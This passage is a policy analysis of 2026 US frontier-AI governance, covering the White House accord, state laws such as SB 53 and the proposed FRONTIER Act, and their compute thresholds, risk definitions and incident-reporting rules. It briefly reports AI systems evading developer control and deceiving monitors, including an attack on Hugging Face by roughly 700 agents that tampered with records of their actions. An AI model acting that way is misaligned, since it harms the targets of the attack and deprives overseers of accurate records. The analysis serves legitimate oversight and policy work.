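Officials also had to design a voluntary scheme. Developers could ask whether a model was covered and give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners," who would try it before the public. The order sets no minimum period, so a single day would satisfy it. According to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a draft in May had allowed 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14. The order also states that its section on frontier models does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval before release, so reviewers have no power under the order to delay a model even if they find a serious danger.

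The administration presented the finished framework to AI companies on 4 August and decided not to publish it. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, described its contents using press reports and unnamed sources. The framework reportedly covers models that have state-of-the-art capabilities, pose a national security risk and are closed, meaning the developer keeps the weights private. One person familiar with the briefing said officials had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk."

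Companies were reportedly asked to submit models that were nearly ready for launch. By then their own staff may have been using a model for months, though the framework seems to restrict employees' access during the review.

On 29 September the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. As the Center for AI Safety's newsletter explains (Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*), "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The accord is not limited to systems that outperform humans. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that each company should set up:

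1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks and any tendency to enter computer systems without permission.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company acts on them.

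On paper, this design is better than the 2023 commitments because it includes people whose job is to check. The signatories accepted that governments might eventually turn the measures into law. Trump called the accord morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start," while Trump's adviser David Sacks credited the companies with "accepting responsibility" for safety.

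Trump then announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October, a task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. In *Trump unveils AI task force*, Ruberry (2026) reported that its members include the vice president and the defence and Treasury secretaries. They have 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the federal government should be responsible for.

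The force adopted its charter on 15 October. According to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, this started the 120 days, so the report should arrive by mid-February 2027. One of the vice chairs is building a system for companies to warn the government of breaches and other incidents. The force's leaders told companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action", but the force did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first meeting.

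### The deadlines of December and January

The task force and the six companies did not agree on any dates for the accord until 3 December. Reports in September listed xAI as a signatory, while those in December listed SpaceX, which had bought xAI earlier in the year. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) sets out the commitments, which are the same for every company.

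| What each company has agreed to do | By |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Make public a plan, with dates, for building technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt internal standards that set a minimum for the controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene independent board members to check that the company is complying | 31 January 2027 |

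The accord carries no penalty for missing a deadline (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). A company that missed one would risk bad publicity and the administration's displeasure. The Federal Trade Commission, whose chairman is a vice chair of the task force, might be able to use its power to act against companies that deceive consumers. It has often done so when companies broke their own privacy policies, but it would be harder to show that a company had deceived consumers by not having a safety team.

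A company could also meet every deadline without much changing. It has to hire an auditor by 31 December, but no date has been set for the auditor to finish. It only has to "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee. The controls are supposed to monitor "key areas," but *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reported that these had still not been fully defined.

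### The case for voluntary rules

Voluntary rules can be quicker to develop than laws. In one case, a list of dated tasks came 65 days after an accord was signed, while Congress had been discussing laws on frontier AI since 2023 without passing one.

Voluntary commitments are also easier to change than laws. Wang and colleagues, who are otherwise critical of them, accept that they let companies try different methods, aim for something other than the lowest legal risk, and follow one set of practices across countries with different laws. This flexibility matters while the science is immature and nobody yet knows what a good audit of a frontier model should include. If Congress wrote a method into law in 2026, companies might still be following it years after researchers had found a better one.

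The argument is much weaker for duties that don't depend on new science, such as naming a company's auditor or reporting a break-in within a day.

Some supporters would like the industry to run its own regulator. In *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, Daws (2026) reports that Clayton may let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. Clayton used to chair the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises American financial markets, so he knows the best-known example well, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). This private body writes rules for stockbrokers, inspects them, and can fine or expel them.

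Joining the accord is voluntary, but federal law requires nearly all brokers who deal with the public to join FINRA. The SEC approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its penalties. Congress created the legal basis for this system in 1938 and would have to pass another statute to copy it for AI. FINRA also supervises about 3,000 firms, so no single firm dominates it, whereas an AI body with six members would depend on the companies it was supposed to discipline.

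The nuclear industry may be a closer model. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends experienced staff from other plants to inspect each member. Utilities took the institute seriously partly because an accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them, and AI companies are in a similar position. But the institute has always worked alongside a federal regulator that licenses every plant and can shut plants down.

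### The case against

The main objection to voluntary commitments is that they are weakest when a company has the most to lose by keeping them. Suppose an auditor tells a company in March that its next model isn't safe to release, and a rival is due to launch in April. The accord doesn't require the company to wait, and if it waited, it would lose customers to a rival that had accepted more risk. A binding law would remove some of that pressure by making the rival wait too.

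Voluntary commitments also cover only the companies that make them. Microsoft and Amazon develop AI models, but neither signed the accord. The August framework appears to leave out open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights. As Nolan notes, these include the Chinese models that most worry Washington. An American statute would also be hard to apply to developers in China, but it could at least cover every company in the United States.

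Groups that rarely agree criticised the secrecy of the August framework. In a letter to the president on 9 September, ARI (2026) and 27 other organisations asked the administration to publish it. The signatories included Public Citizen, which campaigns for strict rules, and Americans for Prosperity, which campaigns for light ones. They argued that a rulebook known only to the largest companies could help them shape the market, and that Congress needed to see the framework to write a law. They accepted that officials might have to withhold some parts for national security.

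That seems a reasonable compromise. There is a good case for keeping the test questions secret, because a developer who knew them could train a model to score just below the threshold. It is hard to think of a similar reason for hiding which kinds of model the framework covers, how long a review lasts or which agencies take part.

Neither the letter to the president nor the one ARI's coalition sent to Senate leaders that month opposed voluntary review itself. The groups wanted the rules to be public and companies to be bound by standards they hadn't chosen for themselves.

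People who dislike regulation also have reasons to distrust informal rules. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank that signed the letter to the president, called the August arrangement a "de facto licensing regime" and expected it to be more arbitrary than the Biden administration's approach. If officials pressure a company to delay a model, the company has no published criteria to cite and no clear way to appeal, but a statute could provide both.

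Binding rules can fail too, as New York City's experience with mandatory audits of hiring tools shows. Wang and colleagues note that little evidence yet exists on whether voluntary or mandatory AI rules work better. A law will work better than a voluntary commitment only if someone can tell who is covered, check what they did and impose a penalty large enough to deter violations.

### Signs of failure

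Legislators can tell that a voluntary scheme isn't working before a disaster happens. A reliable early sign is that companies keep the promises that help them sell and neglect the expensive ones, as the 2023 scores showed. This pattern doesn't show in averages, so it is better to look at each promise separately.

Companies can also change a voluntary commitment when keeping it puts them at a disadvantage. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its safety framework to say that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first make sure that doing so didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. Even so, promises that depend on what competitors do can weaken across a whole industry at once.

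It is also a bad sign when outsiders hear about problems before the company reports them, as happened with the Hugging Face breach. If the new federal reporting system works, the government should usually hear of such incidents from the developer first.

The accord's auditors will provide another test. A company that takes the audit seriously should be willing to say who its auditor is, what the auditor can see, and whether the auditor may publish criticism. If all six companies have auditors by the middle of 2027 but the public has seen no findings, the accord will have the same weakness as the 2023 commitments.

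### Turning a good promise into law

Safety frameworks are the clearest example of a voluntary practice that became law. Anthropic and OpenAI published theirs in 2023, more companies adopted the idea through the Seoul commitments, and SB 53 then required large developers in California to publish a framework and follow it. The voluntary period was useful because it showed that companies could write these documents and gave legislators examples to read. The law added a penalty and covered companies that had made no voluntary commitment.

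It still leaves companies to choose most of their own promises, so a legislator who copies this approach should also set a minimum.

Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments be precise, suit each company's type of business, and let the public verify them, for instance through a report six months after signing. The same advice works for a statute. To apply it to the accord, Congress could require a finished audit by a fixed date and publication of its main findings, and leave the method to an agency that can update it. Every company that trains a frontier model would then have to do what six have already agreed to do, so those six would find it hard to call the requirement unreasonable.

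A legislature that isn't ready to go that far could write a law that takes effect only if the voluntary scheme falls short. For example, the audit duty could begin on 1 July 2027 for any frontier developer that hadn't published an audit by then. Companies that kept their commitments would be little affected. The EU combines the two approaches differently, by letting developers use its voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers that don't sign the code have to show compliance by other means.

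The next Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, between the two sets of deadlines. Its committees could first ask each of the six companies for its auditor's name and contract terms. In February they could ask whether the board committee had met and what it had decided. A congressional committee can subpoena a company that refuses to answer.

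## Defining which developers and models are covered

A law that requires frontier developers to have an audit must define "frontier developer". A definition that is too narrow leaves out dangerous models, while one that is too broad makes start-ups and universities file reports about models that pose no threat. Legislators can base the definition on the computation used to train a model, the developer's revenue, its spending on AI, and what the model can do.

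California's SB 53 lists sensible criteria for choosing between the four tests. When the state's Department of Technology reviews the law's definitions each year, it must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can check the result. None of the four tests does well on all three criteria.

### What each test catches and misses

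Training compute is the easiest test to apply in advance, because a company has to plan a large training run and reserve chips for it. Models trained with more compute have also tended to be more capable. But compute predicts capability only loosely, so the test covers some large models that turn out to be weak and misses small, efficient models with dangerous skills.

Revenue is simple to measure, and listed companies publish it. A revenue threshold picks out businesses that can afford lawyers and safety staff, but revenue has little to do with how dangerous a model is. The state laws count revenue from all sources, so a supermarket chain that trained a frontier model could qualify as a large developer because of its grocery sales. A laboratory funded entirely by investors could not qualify if it had no revenue.

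A test based on development spending can cover that laboratory, but private companies rarely publish the figure, and accountants can disagree about what to include in it. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) tries to limit such disputes by counting money spent on training, fine-tuning, security and evaluation, regardless of how the company records it.

Capability is the criterion closest to what legislators care about, and the June 2026 executive order uses a model's capability for cyberattacks to define which models it covers. But nobody can measure a model's capabilities until the model exists. Test results also depend on the tester's skill, and a model can do more once someone gives it better tools.

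### Calculating training compute

As a rule of thumb, training compute is about six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training tokens. Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model. Tokens are the pieces of text, often a word or part of a word, that the model learns from. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to calculate how to adjust the parameters. Many models use only some of their parameters on any one token, so the calculation counts only these "active" parameters.

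Suppose a developer trains a model with 1 trillion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens:

6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 operations

This is just above the usual American threshold of 10^26. A model with 200 billion active parameters and 30 trillion tokens comes out lower:

6 × (2 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations

This model is well below the American threshold but above the EU's threshold of 10^25.

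Guidelines from the European Commission (2025) also describe a hardware-based method, which multiplies the number of chips by their speed, the share of that speed they achieve in practice, and the running time. For example, 30,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second, working at 40% of that speed, would reach 10^26 operations in about 97 days. An inspector who knew how many chips a company had rented could use this method to check the company's own figure.

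The American laws and bills also count the operations used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The smaller model in the example would therefore cross 10^26 operations if its developer used another 6.4 × 10^25 to improve it.

### The main laws compared

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) use the same thresholds as California. The June discussion draft of the U.S. House's *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* added a revenue test for all developers.

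| Law or bill | Model test | Developers with basic duties | Developers with heavier duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois | More than 10^26 operations | Any that trains such a model | Revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year |
| Great American AI Act draft | More than 10^26 | Revenue above $50 million in the previous calendar year | Revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year |
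| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | More than 10^26 | Any that trains such a model | Two higher tiers, based on revenue and spending |
| EU AI Act | General-purpose, presumed above 10^23; "systemic risk," presumed above 10^25 | Any that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market | Any whose model has systemic risk |

The first version of New York's law instead covered only models whose training compute cost more than $100 million and models distilled from them, meaning models trained to imitate a larger one. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the 2026 amendments removed both provisions. New York still exempts academic research at its accredited universities. The amended law and the Illinois law both take effect on 1 January 2027, although Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes that many of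 the Illinois duties begin in 2028.

Most businesses that use AI fall outside these laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) says that a company isn't a frontier developer under the New York law if it only uses or hosts other companies' models or builds applications on them.

The EU's test has no revenue requirement. A developer must notify the Commission's AI Office within two weeks of reaching 10^25 floating-point operations in training, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The developer can then argue that its model doesn't pose a systemic risk despite its size. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing a systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are comparable to those of the most advanced models.

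### The FRONTIER Act's tiers

The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July 2026, divides developers into three tiers:

- **Frontier developers** have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, or have started to.
- **Large frontier developers** also had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months.
- **Very large frontier developers** had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion over the same period.

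Each tier adds duties to those of the tier below, starting with basic disclosure and incident reporting and ending with continuing assessment by a licensed outside body. The bill combines the revenue and spending of companies under common control, so a developer can't escape a tier by moving its research into a subsidiary. Officials would reapply the tests for each tier on the first day of each month.

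Three hypothetical developers show how much the choice of test matters. The first, a giant, sells AI services around the world. The second, a laboratory, has rich investors and uses its models only internally. The third, a publisher, releases its models' weights for anyone to download, and it trained the larger of the two models in the compute example.

| | Giant | Laboratory | Publisher |
|---|---|---|---|
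| Largest training run | 5 × 10^26 | 2 × 10^26 | 1.2 × 10^26 |
| Revenue, last calendar year | $30 billion | None | $100 million |
| Revenue, last 36 months | $60 billion | None | $200 million |
| AI development spending, last 36 months | $40 billion | $3 billion | $1.2 billion |
| **Status in the three states** | Large | Basic | Basic |
| **Status under the June draft** | Large | Not covered | Basic |
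| **Status under the FRONTIER Act** | Very large | Basic | Large |
| **Status under the EU AI Act** | Systemic risk presumed | Probably not covered until it offers a model in the EU | Systemic risk presumed |

The giant is in the top tier everywhere. The June draft did not cover the laboratory at all, and the July bill puts it only in the lowest tier, because the higher tiers require both revenue and spending. The laboratory could spend $30 billion and stay in the lowest tier as long as it sold nothing. If the sponsors want the heavier duties to match the danger a developer poses, they should drop the revenue requirement and rely on spending.

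The publisher would have heavier duties under the FRONTIER Act than under state law, because its revenue is modest but its spending is high. By contrast, a business with $600 million in annual revenue that spent $200 million on one frontier model would count as large under California law but would have only basic duties under the federal bill. If the publisher had trained only the smaller model, with 3.6 × 10^25 operations, none of the American laws or bills in the table would cover it, but the EU would still presume that the model poses a systemic risk.

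### What counts as a catastrophe

The compute and money thresholds determine which companies a law covers, and the definition of catastrophic risk determines much of what they have to look for. In the three state laws and the FRONTIER Act, that definition has four parts: a minimum amount of harm, a single incident, a listed cause, and some exclusions.

The harm must be death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, and the model must "materially contribute" to it. Legislators chose these numbers by judgment. New York's original law used a similar idea, "critical harm," with thresholds of 100 people or $1 billion. SB 53, New York's current law and the FRONTIER Act don't count a fall in share prices as property damage, so a market panic that cut company valuations by $100 billion would not qualify for that reason alone.

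The single-incident requirement creates a larger gap. Suppose AI agents steal $15,000 from each of 100,000 people, for a total of $1.5 billion. A court would have to decide whether that was one incident or 100,000, because the laws don't define "incident." The June federal draft left the requirement out, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) pointed out, but the July bill put it in. One reason to keep it is that hundreds of millions of people may use a popular model, and its small contributions to unrelated accidents could otherwise add up to a "catastrophe."

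The harm must also come about in one of these ways:

- The model helps someone create or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- The model carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

The FRONTIER Act adds help with a "cyber weapon" to the first item but doesn't define the term. This addition partly fills the gap in SB 53 for attacks that a criminal directs step by step. None of the lists includes conventional explosives, so a bomb that killed 60 people would fall outside the weapons clause even if a model had helped design it. In May, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) recommended that federal reviews of new models cover explosives too.

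The most disputed exclusion concerns public information. A risk doesn't count if it comes from information already available "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model, the broad class of AI models that includes frontier models. This is fair to a developer whose model only repeated a page from a library textbook. But the fear about biological weapons is largely that a model will help someone use public facts, and a developer could argue that every fact the model gave was already public. The better reading is probably that tailored advice isn't available in a similar form elsewhere, but a legislator could settle the matter by stating that the exclusion doesn't cover advice or troubleshooting.

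The words "other than a foundation model" also prevent one company's release of a dangerous model from letting every later developer call the same help publicly available. The FRONTIER Act has these words in its exclusion but not in its weapons clause, which covers only "assistance that is not publicly available." A developer might use that difference to claim that a rival's downloadable model had already made the assistance public. The sponsors could close the loophole by repeating the phrase in the weapons clause.

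The definition of "catastrophic risk" doesn't cover large-scale political manipulation or mass unemployment, though people fear both. It also omits a gradual loss of control, in which institutions hand over so many decisions to AI that people can no longer take them back. Such a loss is left out because there may be no single incident. The definition also exempts lawful activity by the federal government, including military use. Recursive self-improvement matters under these laws only if it leads to one of the listed harms. Legislators may have good reasons to deal with some of these dangers elsewhere, but they shouldn't assume that a law on catastrophic risk covers them.

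### How definitions age

A fixed compute threshold becomes less accurate at identifying the most capable models as developers learn to train them with less compute. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months. If that continued, two years later a developer could match a model trained with 10^26 operations using about 1.25 × 10^25, an eighth as many. A law with a threshold of 10^26 would cover only the first model. Cheaper chips would also let more companies cross the threshold with models that were no longer near the frontier.

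Distillation makes it harder to define which models are covered. A company can train a small model on a large model's answers and reproduce some of the large model's abilities at a fraction of the cost. After the 2026 amendments, New York's law covers the small model only if its own training crosses the threshold. The EU's AI Act counts the compute a developer uses to generate artificial training data, so it may cover some distilled models. Covering every distilled model would go too far, since many small, harmless models have learned from the outputs of larger ones.

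Outsiders can also change a model after its release, for example by removing its safeguards. SB 53 covers a person who has used, or intends to use, enough compute to meet the threshold, so someone who lightly modifies another company's model doesn't become a frontier developer. In the EU, a company that modifies a model generally counts as the provider of a new one if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the 3.6 × 10^25 model, that means more than 1.2 × 10^25 operations, which is far more than someone would need to remove safeguards. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reports that the Commission expects few current modifications to reach the one-third threshold.

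None of the American definitions counts the compute used when a model runs. A model can often solve harder problems if it has longer to reason, or if many copies work together, as about 700 agents did in the attack on Hugging Face. Two companies could get very different results from identical models by running them with different amounts of compute, but both models would fall on the same side of the training threshold.

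The American definitions apply once training starts, so they cover models that a company uses only internally. But SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act require only large developers to report on the risks of internal use. The hypothetical laboratory could therefore build the most capable model in the world, keep it secret, and have little to report unless something went wrong.

California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53's findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risks and require another law.

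### Keeping the thresholds up to date

Legislators can keep the power to change these definitions, as California's have, or give it to an agency. California's method keeps elected officials in charge, but the legislature may not act on a state department's advice for years.

The FRONTIER Act would let a new Commerce Department official change the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation, but only upwards. The official would have to review them at least every two years and give companies at least 180 days' notice before a change took effect. The review would have to consider advances in the efficiency of algorithms and hardware, which would often be a reason to lower the compute threshold, but the official couldn't lower it. The sponsors may have wanted to reassure small companies that an agency couldn't suddenly bring them under the law. But the official could only narrow the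 law's coverage, even if the original thresholds missed dangerous companies.

The EU allows the Commission to raise or lower its compute threshold. An American legislature that found this discretion too broad could set a floor, such as 10^25 operations, and let the agency choose any threshold above it. Companies below the floor would then know that the agency could not extend the rules to them.

Americans for Responsible Innovation would base coverage on the developer rather than the model. It proposes federal review for companies that spent at least $100 million on compute for frontier training in the past 12 months, or that earn at least $500 million a year from AI. A laboratory with no revenue would therefore qualify if it spent enough on training. The group argues that capability now depends on the surrounding software and computing power as well as the model, so definitions based on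 one model may soon be obsolete. But dollar thresholds also become outdated, because a company spending just under $100 million can do more training each year as chips improve. These thresholds would also miss a small company with a cheap but dangerous model.

The best defence against missing a highly capable model is probably a power to designate individual models on the basis of tests, as in the EU. An agency would use compute or spending thresholds to decide which developers to watch routinely, and could add a model below the threshold if tests showed it was capable enough. The agency would need competent testers and a way to learn about such models. Developers would need published criteria and a right to challenge a designation, or they couldn't plan.

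### Whether the laws make open-weight release impossible

Publishing a model's weights lets researchers study it and lets companies run it without sending their data to anyone. Opponents of frontier AI laws fear that these laws will end this practice. Developers can't recall published copies or keep the safeguards on them in place, so opponents argue that a duty to reduce catastrophic risk may leave developers no safe choice but to keep the weights private. Critics of California's SB 1047 made a similar argument in 2024 about the bill's shutdown requirement, although the final version of the requirement applied only to models under the developer's control.

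The FRONTIER Act gives these critics some support. It lists releasing a model's weights as an example of a "substantial modification" when the release calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. A company that first sold access to a model and later published its weights might therefore need to issue a second report. Outside assessors would also judge whether the expected benefits of a very large developer's model outweigh its catastrophic risk, which would be harder to show if anyone could alter the model. An emergency order against a published model could stop the developer's own work on it but would do little about copies already on other people's computers.

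Supporters reply that none of these laws or bills forbids publishing weights. Smaller open models fall below the American threshold, and SB 53 mainly requires disclosure. Before release, a developer above the threshold can test a version with its safeguards removed and publish the weights if that version adds little to what an attacker could already do. The EU also exempts many open models from some documentation duties, unless the models pose systemic risk.

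Each side is right about some models. The state laws are unlikely to stop anyone from publishing a model that can't give much help with a weapon or a serious cyberattack. A strict law would make it very difficult to publish a model that could give that help once users removed its safeguards, and preventing that release would be one of the law's purposes. The two sides mainly disagree about how soon open models will reach that point, and whether the benefits to researchers and defenders would still justify publishing them. A legislator who wants to protect open release could require developers to compare a model's danger with what people could do using other available tools. But that comparison should exclude other frontier models, because otherwise each risky release would make the next one easier to defend.

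## Setting developers' duties and the penalties for breaking them

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and most later American laws and bills on frontier AI build on it. It requires developers to write a safety framework, publish a report when they release a model, report serious incidents, inform the state about risks from models they use internally, and protect employees who raise concerns. New York, Illinois and the sponsors of the federal bills kept most of these duties but differed on how much discretion to give developers, how quickly they must report incidents, and how large the fines for violations should be.

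### Safety frameworks

Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a safety framework on its website and follow it. The text archived by AGORA lists ten subjects the framework must cover, including the capabilities that would make a model dangerous, the safeguards for models that reach them, the company's use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights, and the risk that a model used internally gets around the people overseeing it. The company must review the framework at least once a year.

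The law requires a company only to describe its approach to each subject. A company that rarely uses outside assessors could comply by explaining when it uses them.

Companies can also change their frameworks, and SB 53 gives them 30 days after a material change to publish the new version and a justification. The text therefore appears to let a company weaken a safeguard and release a model before disclosing the change. A better rule would require companies to publish any change that weakens a safeguard before the change takes effect.

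New York and Illinois require similar frameworks, though the framework and audit duties are among those that start later in Illinois, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The list of subjects in the July version of the FRONTIER Act is close to California's but has no separate item on applying safeguards. The omission is probably a drafting slip, since a later item refers to "such mitigation."

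Companies that sign the EU's code of practice write a comparable document and send it to the European Commission's AI Office. The public may see only a summary. This lets the AI Office read details that a company might not want to publish, but it gives outsiders less chance to notice a weak promise.

### Who decides what is safe enough

Suppose two companies have models that are equally able to help someone make a weapon. The first has promised in its framework never to release such a model without an outside test, while the second has promised only to "consider" one. If both release their models untested, only the first has broken SB 53. If the government had set the standard, the law would treat them alike.

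The main difference between the bills is who decides how much risk the public has to bear. Deadlines and fines only affect how firmly the law holds a company to that decision. In a statement from her office on the SAFE AI Act, Representative Sara Jacobs complained that "the companies write their own rules."

| Law or bill | Who decides what is safe enough | Main breach |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, RAISE Act, SB 315 | The developer | Having no framework, or not following it |
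| EU AI Act and code of practice | The developer proposes limits, and the Commission can demand more | Failing to assess and reduce systemic risk |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | An agency sets minimum requirements for frameworks; licensed assessors judge whether those of the largest developers are adequate | Having a framework below the minimum, or not following it |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Government | Failing to meet the government's standard |

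Supporters of company-written frameworks argue that the companies have most of the expertise and that the science is moving quickly. Ziosi and colleagues describe SB 53 as a way to trust companies to design their own risk management while the government checks their claims.

Government may also be unable to write a good standard yet. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, criticized a federal framework OpenAI proposed on these grounds, pointing out that tests for severe risks, comparable transparency reports and outside audits all depend on methods that don't yet exist.

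The FRONTIER Act tries to avoid the problem by setting a general goal. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, another think tank, praises it for having assessors judge whether a framework is adequate instead of writing technical standards into law. But the goal is less demanding than it sounds. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says assessors would ask whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

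Consider a model with a 1% chance of causing a million deaths. At the $10 million per death that US agencies use, the expected loss is:

1% × 1,000,000 × $10 million = $100 billion

If assessors expected the model to bring $150 billion in benefits, it would pass. The bill doesn't tell them to count deaths this way, but the definition allows it. Many voters would surely reject that bargain, especially since most of the benefits could go to people other than those at risk. Sponsors who don't want this result should cap the risk, whatever the benefits.

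Government already knows enough to require companies to test for each danger the law lists, state in advance which result would stop a release, and protect their model weights to a recognised level of security. An agency could add numerical limits later, once testers agree on how to measure the risk.

### Transparency reports at release

SB 53 requires a developer to publish a report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. Smaller frontier developers must report basic product information, including the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and how far outsiders were involved. They can put this information in the "system card" that many companies already publish with a new model.

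The fixed date settles arguments like the one over Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose safety report came out weeks after the model. But the law doesn't specify which tests a company must run or how to present the results, so readers may not be able to compare two companies' reports. A summary can also be so short that it gives only the company's conclusion.

Developers may black out trade secrets and details that would endanger security. In California they must describe what they removed and why, and keep the original for five years, but they don't have to send it to the state. The July bill from the U.S. House of Representatives would require them to send an unredacted copy to a new Commerce Department official, the under secretary for AI security. That seems a clear improvement, because someone outside the company could tell whether a redaction hides a trade secret or an embarrassing test result.

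The federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, is weaker on false statements than California's SB 53. SB 53 forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk anywhere, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. The FRONTIER Act covers only statements in the transparency report, and only if the company knew they were wrong. An executive who misled a newspaper about a model's safety could break the California law but not this part of the federal bill.

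### Incident reports

A reporting duty depends first on what counts as an incident. SB 53 has four categories:

- Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such behaviour don't count.

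If someone stole the weights of the world's most capable model, the developer would generally not have to tell California until someone was killed or injured. The FRONTIER Act removes this condition for reporting both theft and loss of control.

The Hugging Face breach injured nobody, so deception was probably the only ground on which SB 53 would have required OpenAI to report it. The agents did tamper with records of their actions, but OpenAI could have argued that this wasn't aimed at its monitoring or didn't raise the risk of a catastrophe. Under the FRONTIER Act, loss of control would have been enough to require a report. The June draft of the Great American AI Act had also dropped the need for actual harm but, as the Future of Privacy Forum pointed out, it left out deception, which the July bill restored.

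The sponsors also shortened the usual deadline from 15 days in June to 72 hours in July.

| Law or bill | Usual deadline | Urgent cases | Who receives the usual report |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | 15 days | 24 hours | Office of Emergency Services |
| RAISE Act (New York) | 72 hours | 24 hours | Oversight office in the Department of Financial Services |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | 72 hours | 24 hours | Emergency Management Agency and attorney general |
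| EU code of practice | 10 days for a death; 15 days for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | AI Office |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | 15 days | 24 hours | CAISI |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | 72 hours | 24 hours | Under secretary for AI security |

In the American texts, an urgent case is one with an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Under California's law and the FRONTIER Act, reports of those cases go to the police or a similar authority, which can act at once. Sources disagree on the reporting deadline in Illinois. CSIS, the source for the EU deadlines, gives 15 days, but the Future of Privacy Forum and the bill's sponsor, in a release from the Illinois Senate Democrats, give 72 hours.

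A short reporting deadline lets officials warn other possible victims while an attack is still going on. But the first report will often be wrong, because a company may need weeks to work out what a model did. A sensible rule would require a brief early notice and a fuller account later. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both let developers amend their reports, but neither requires a full analysis of the cause.

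When a reporting deadline starts running can matter more than how long it is. California's reporting period starts when the company discovers the incident, and the FRONTIER Act's starts when the company has enough facts for a reasonable belief that one occurred. A company that took a week to trace an attack to its own agents, as OpenAI did, could therefore wait until about day 22 to tell California and day 10 to tell the Commerce Department. Under both rules, a company that monitors its models badly gets more time to report. Legislators could instead start the period when a reasonably careful developer would have noticed the incident.

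### Models used inside the company

For models that a company never releases, California relies mainly on the confidential risk summaries that large developers send to the Office of Emergency Services.

SB 53 requires developers to send the Office a summary of "any assessment" of the risks from internal use, so a company that carries out few assessments has little to send. The law also gives the Office no power to inspect the model or demand the full assessment. Developers can choose a schedule other than every three months, whereas the FRONTIER Act would require the under secretary to agree to it. That act would also require the largest developers' outside assessors to examine internal use.

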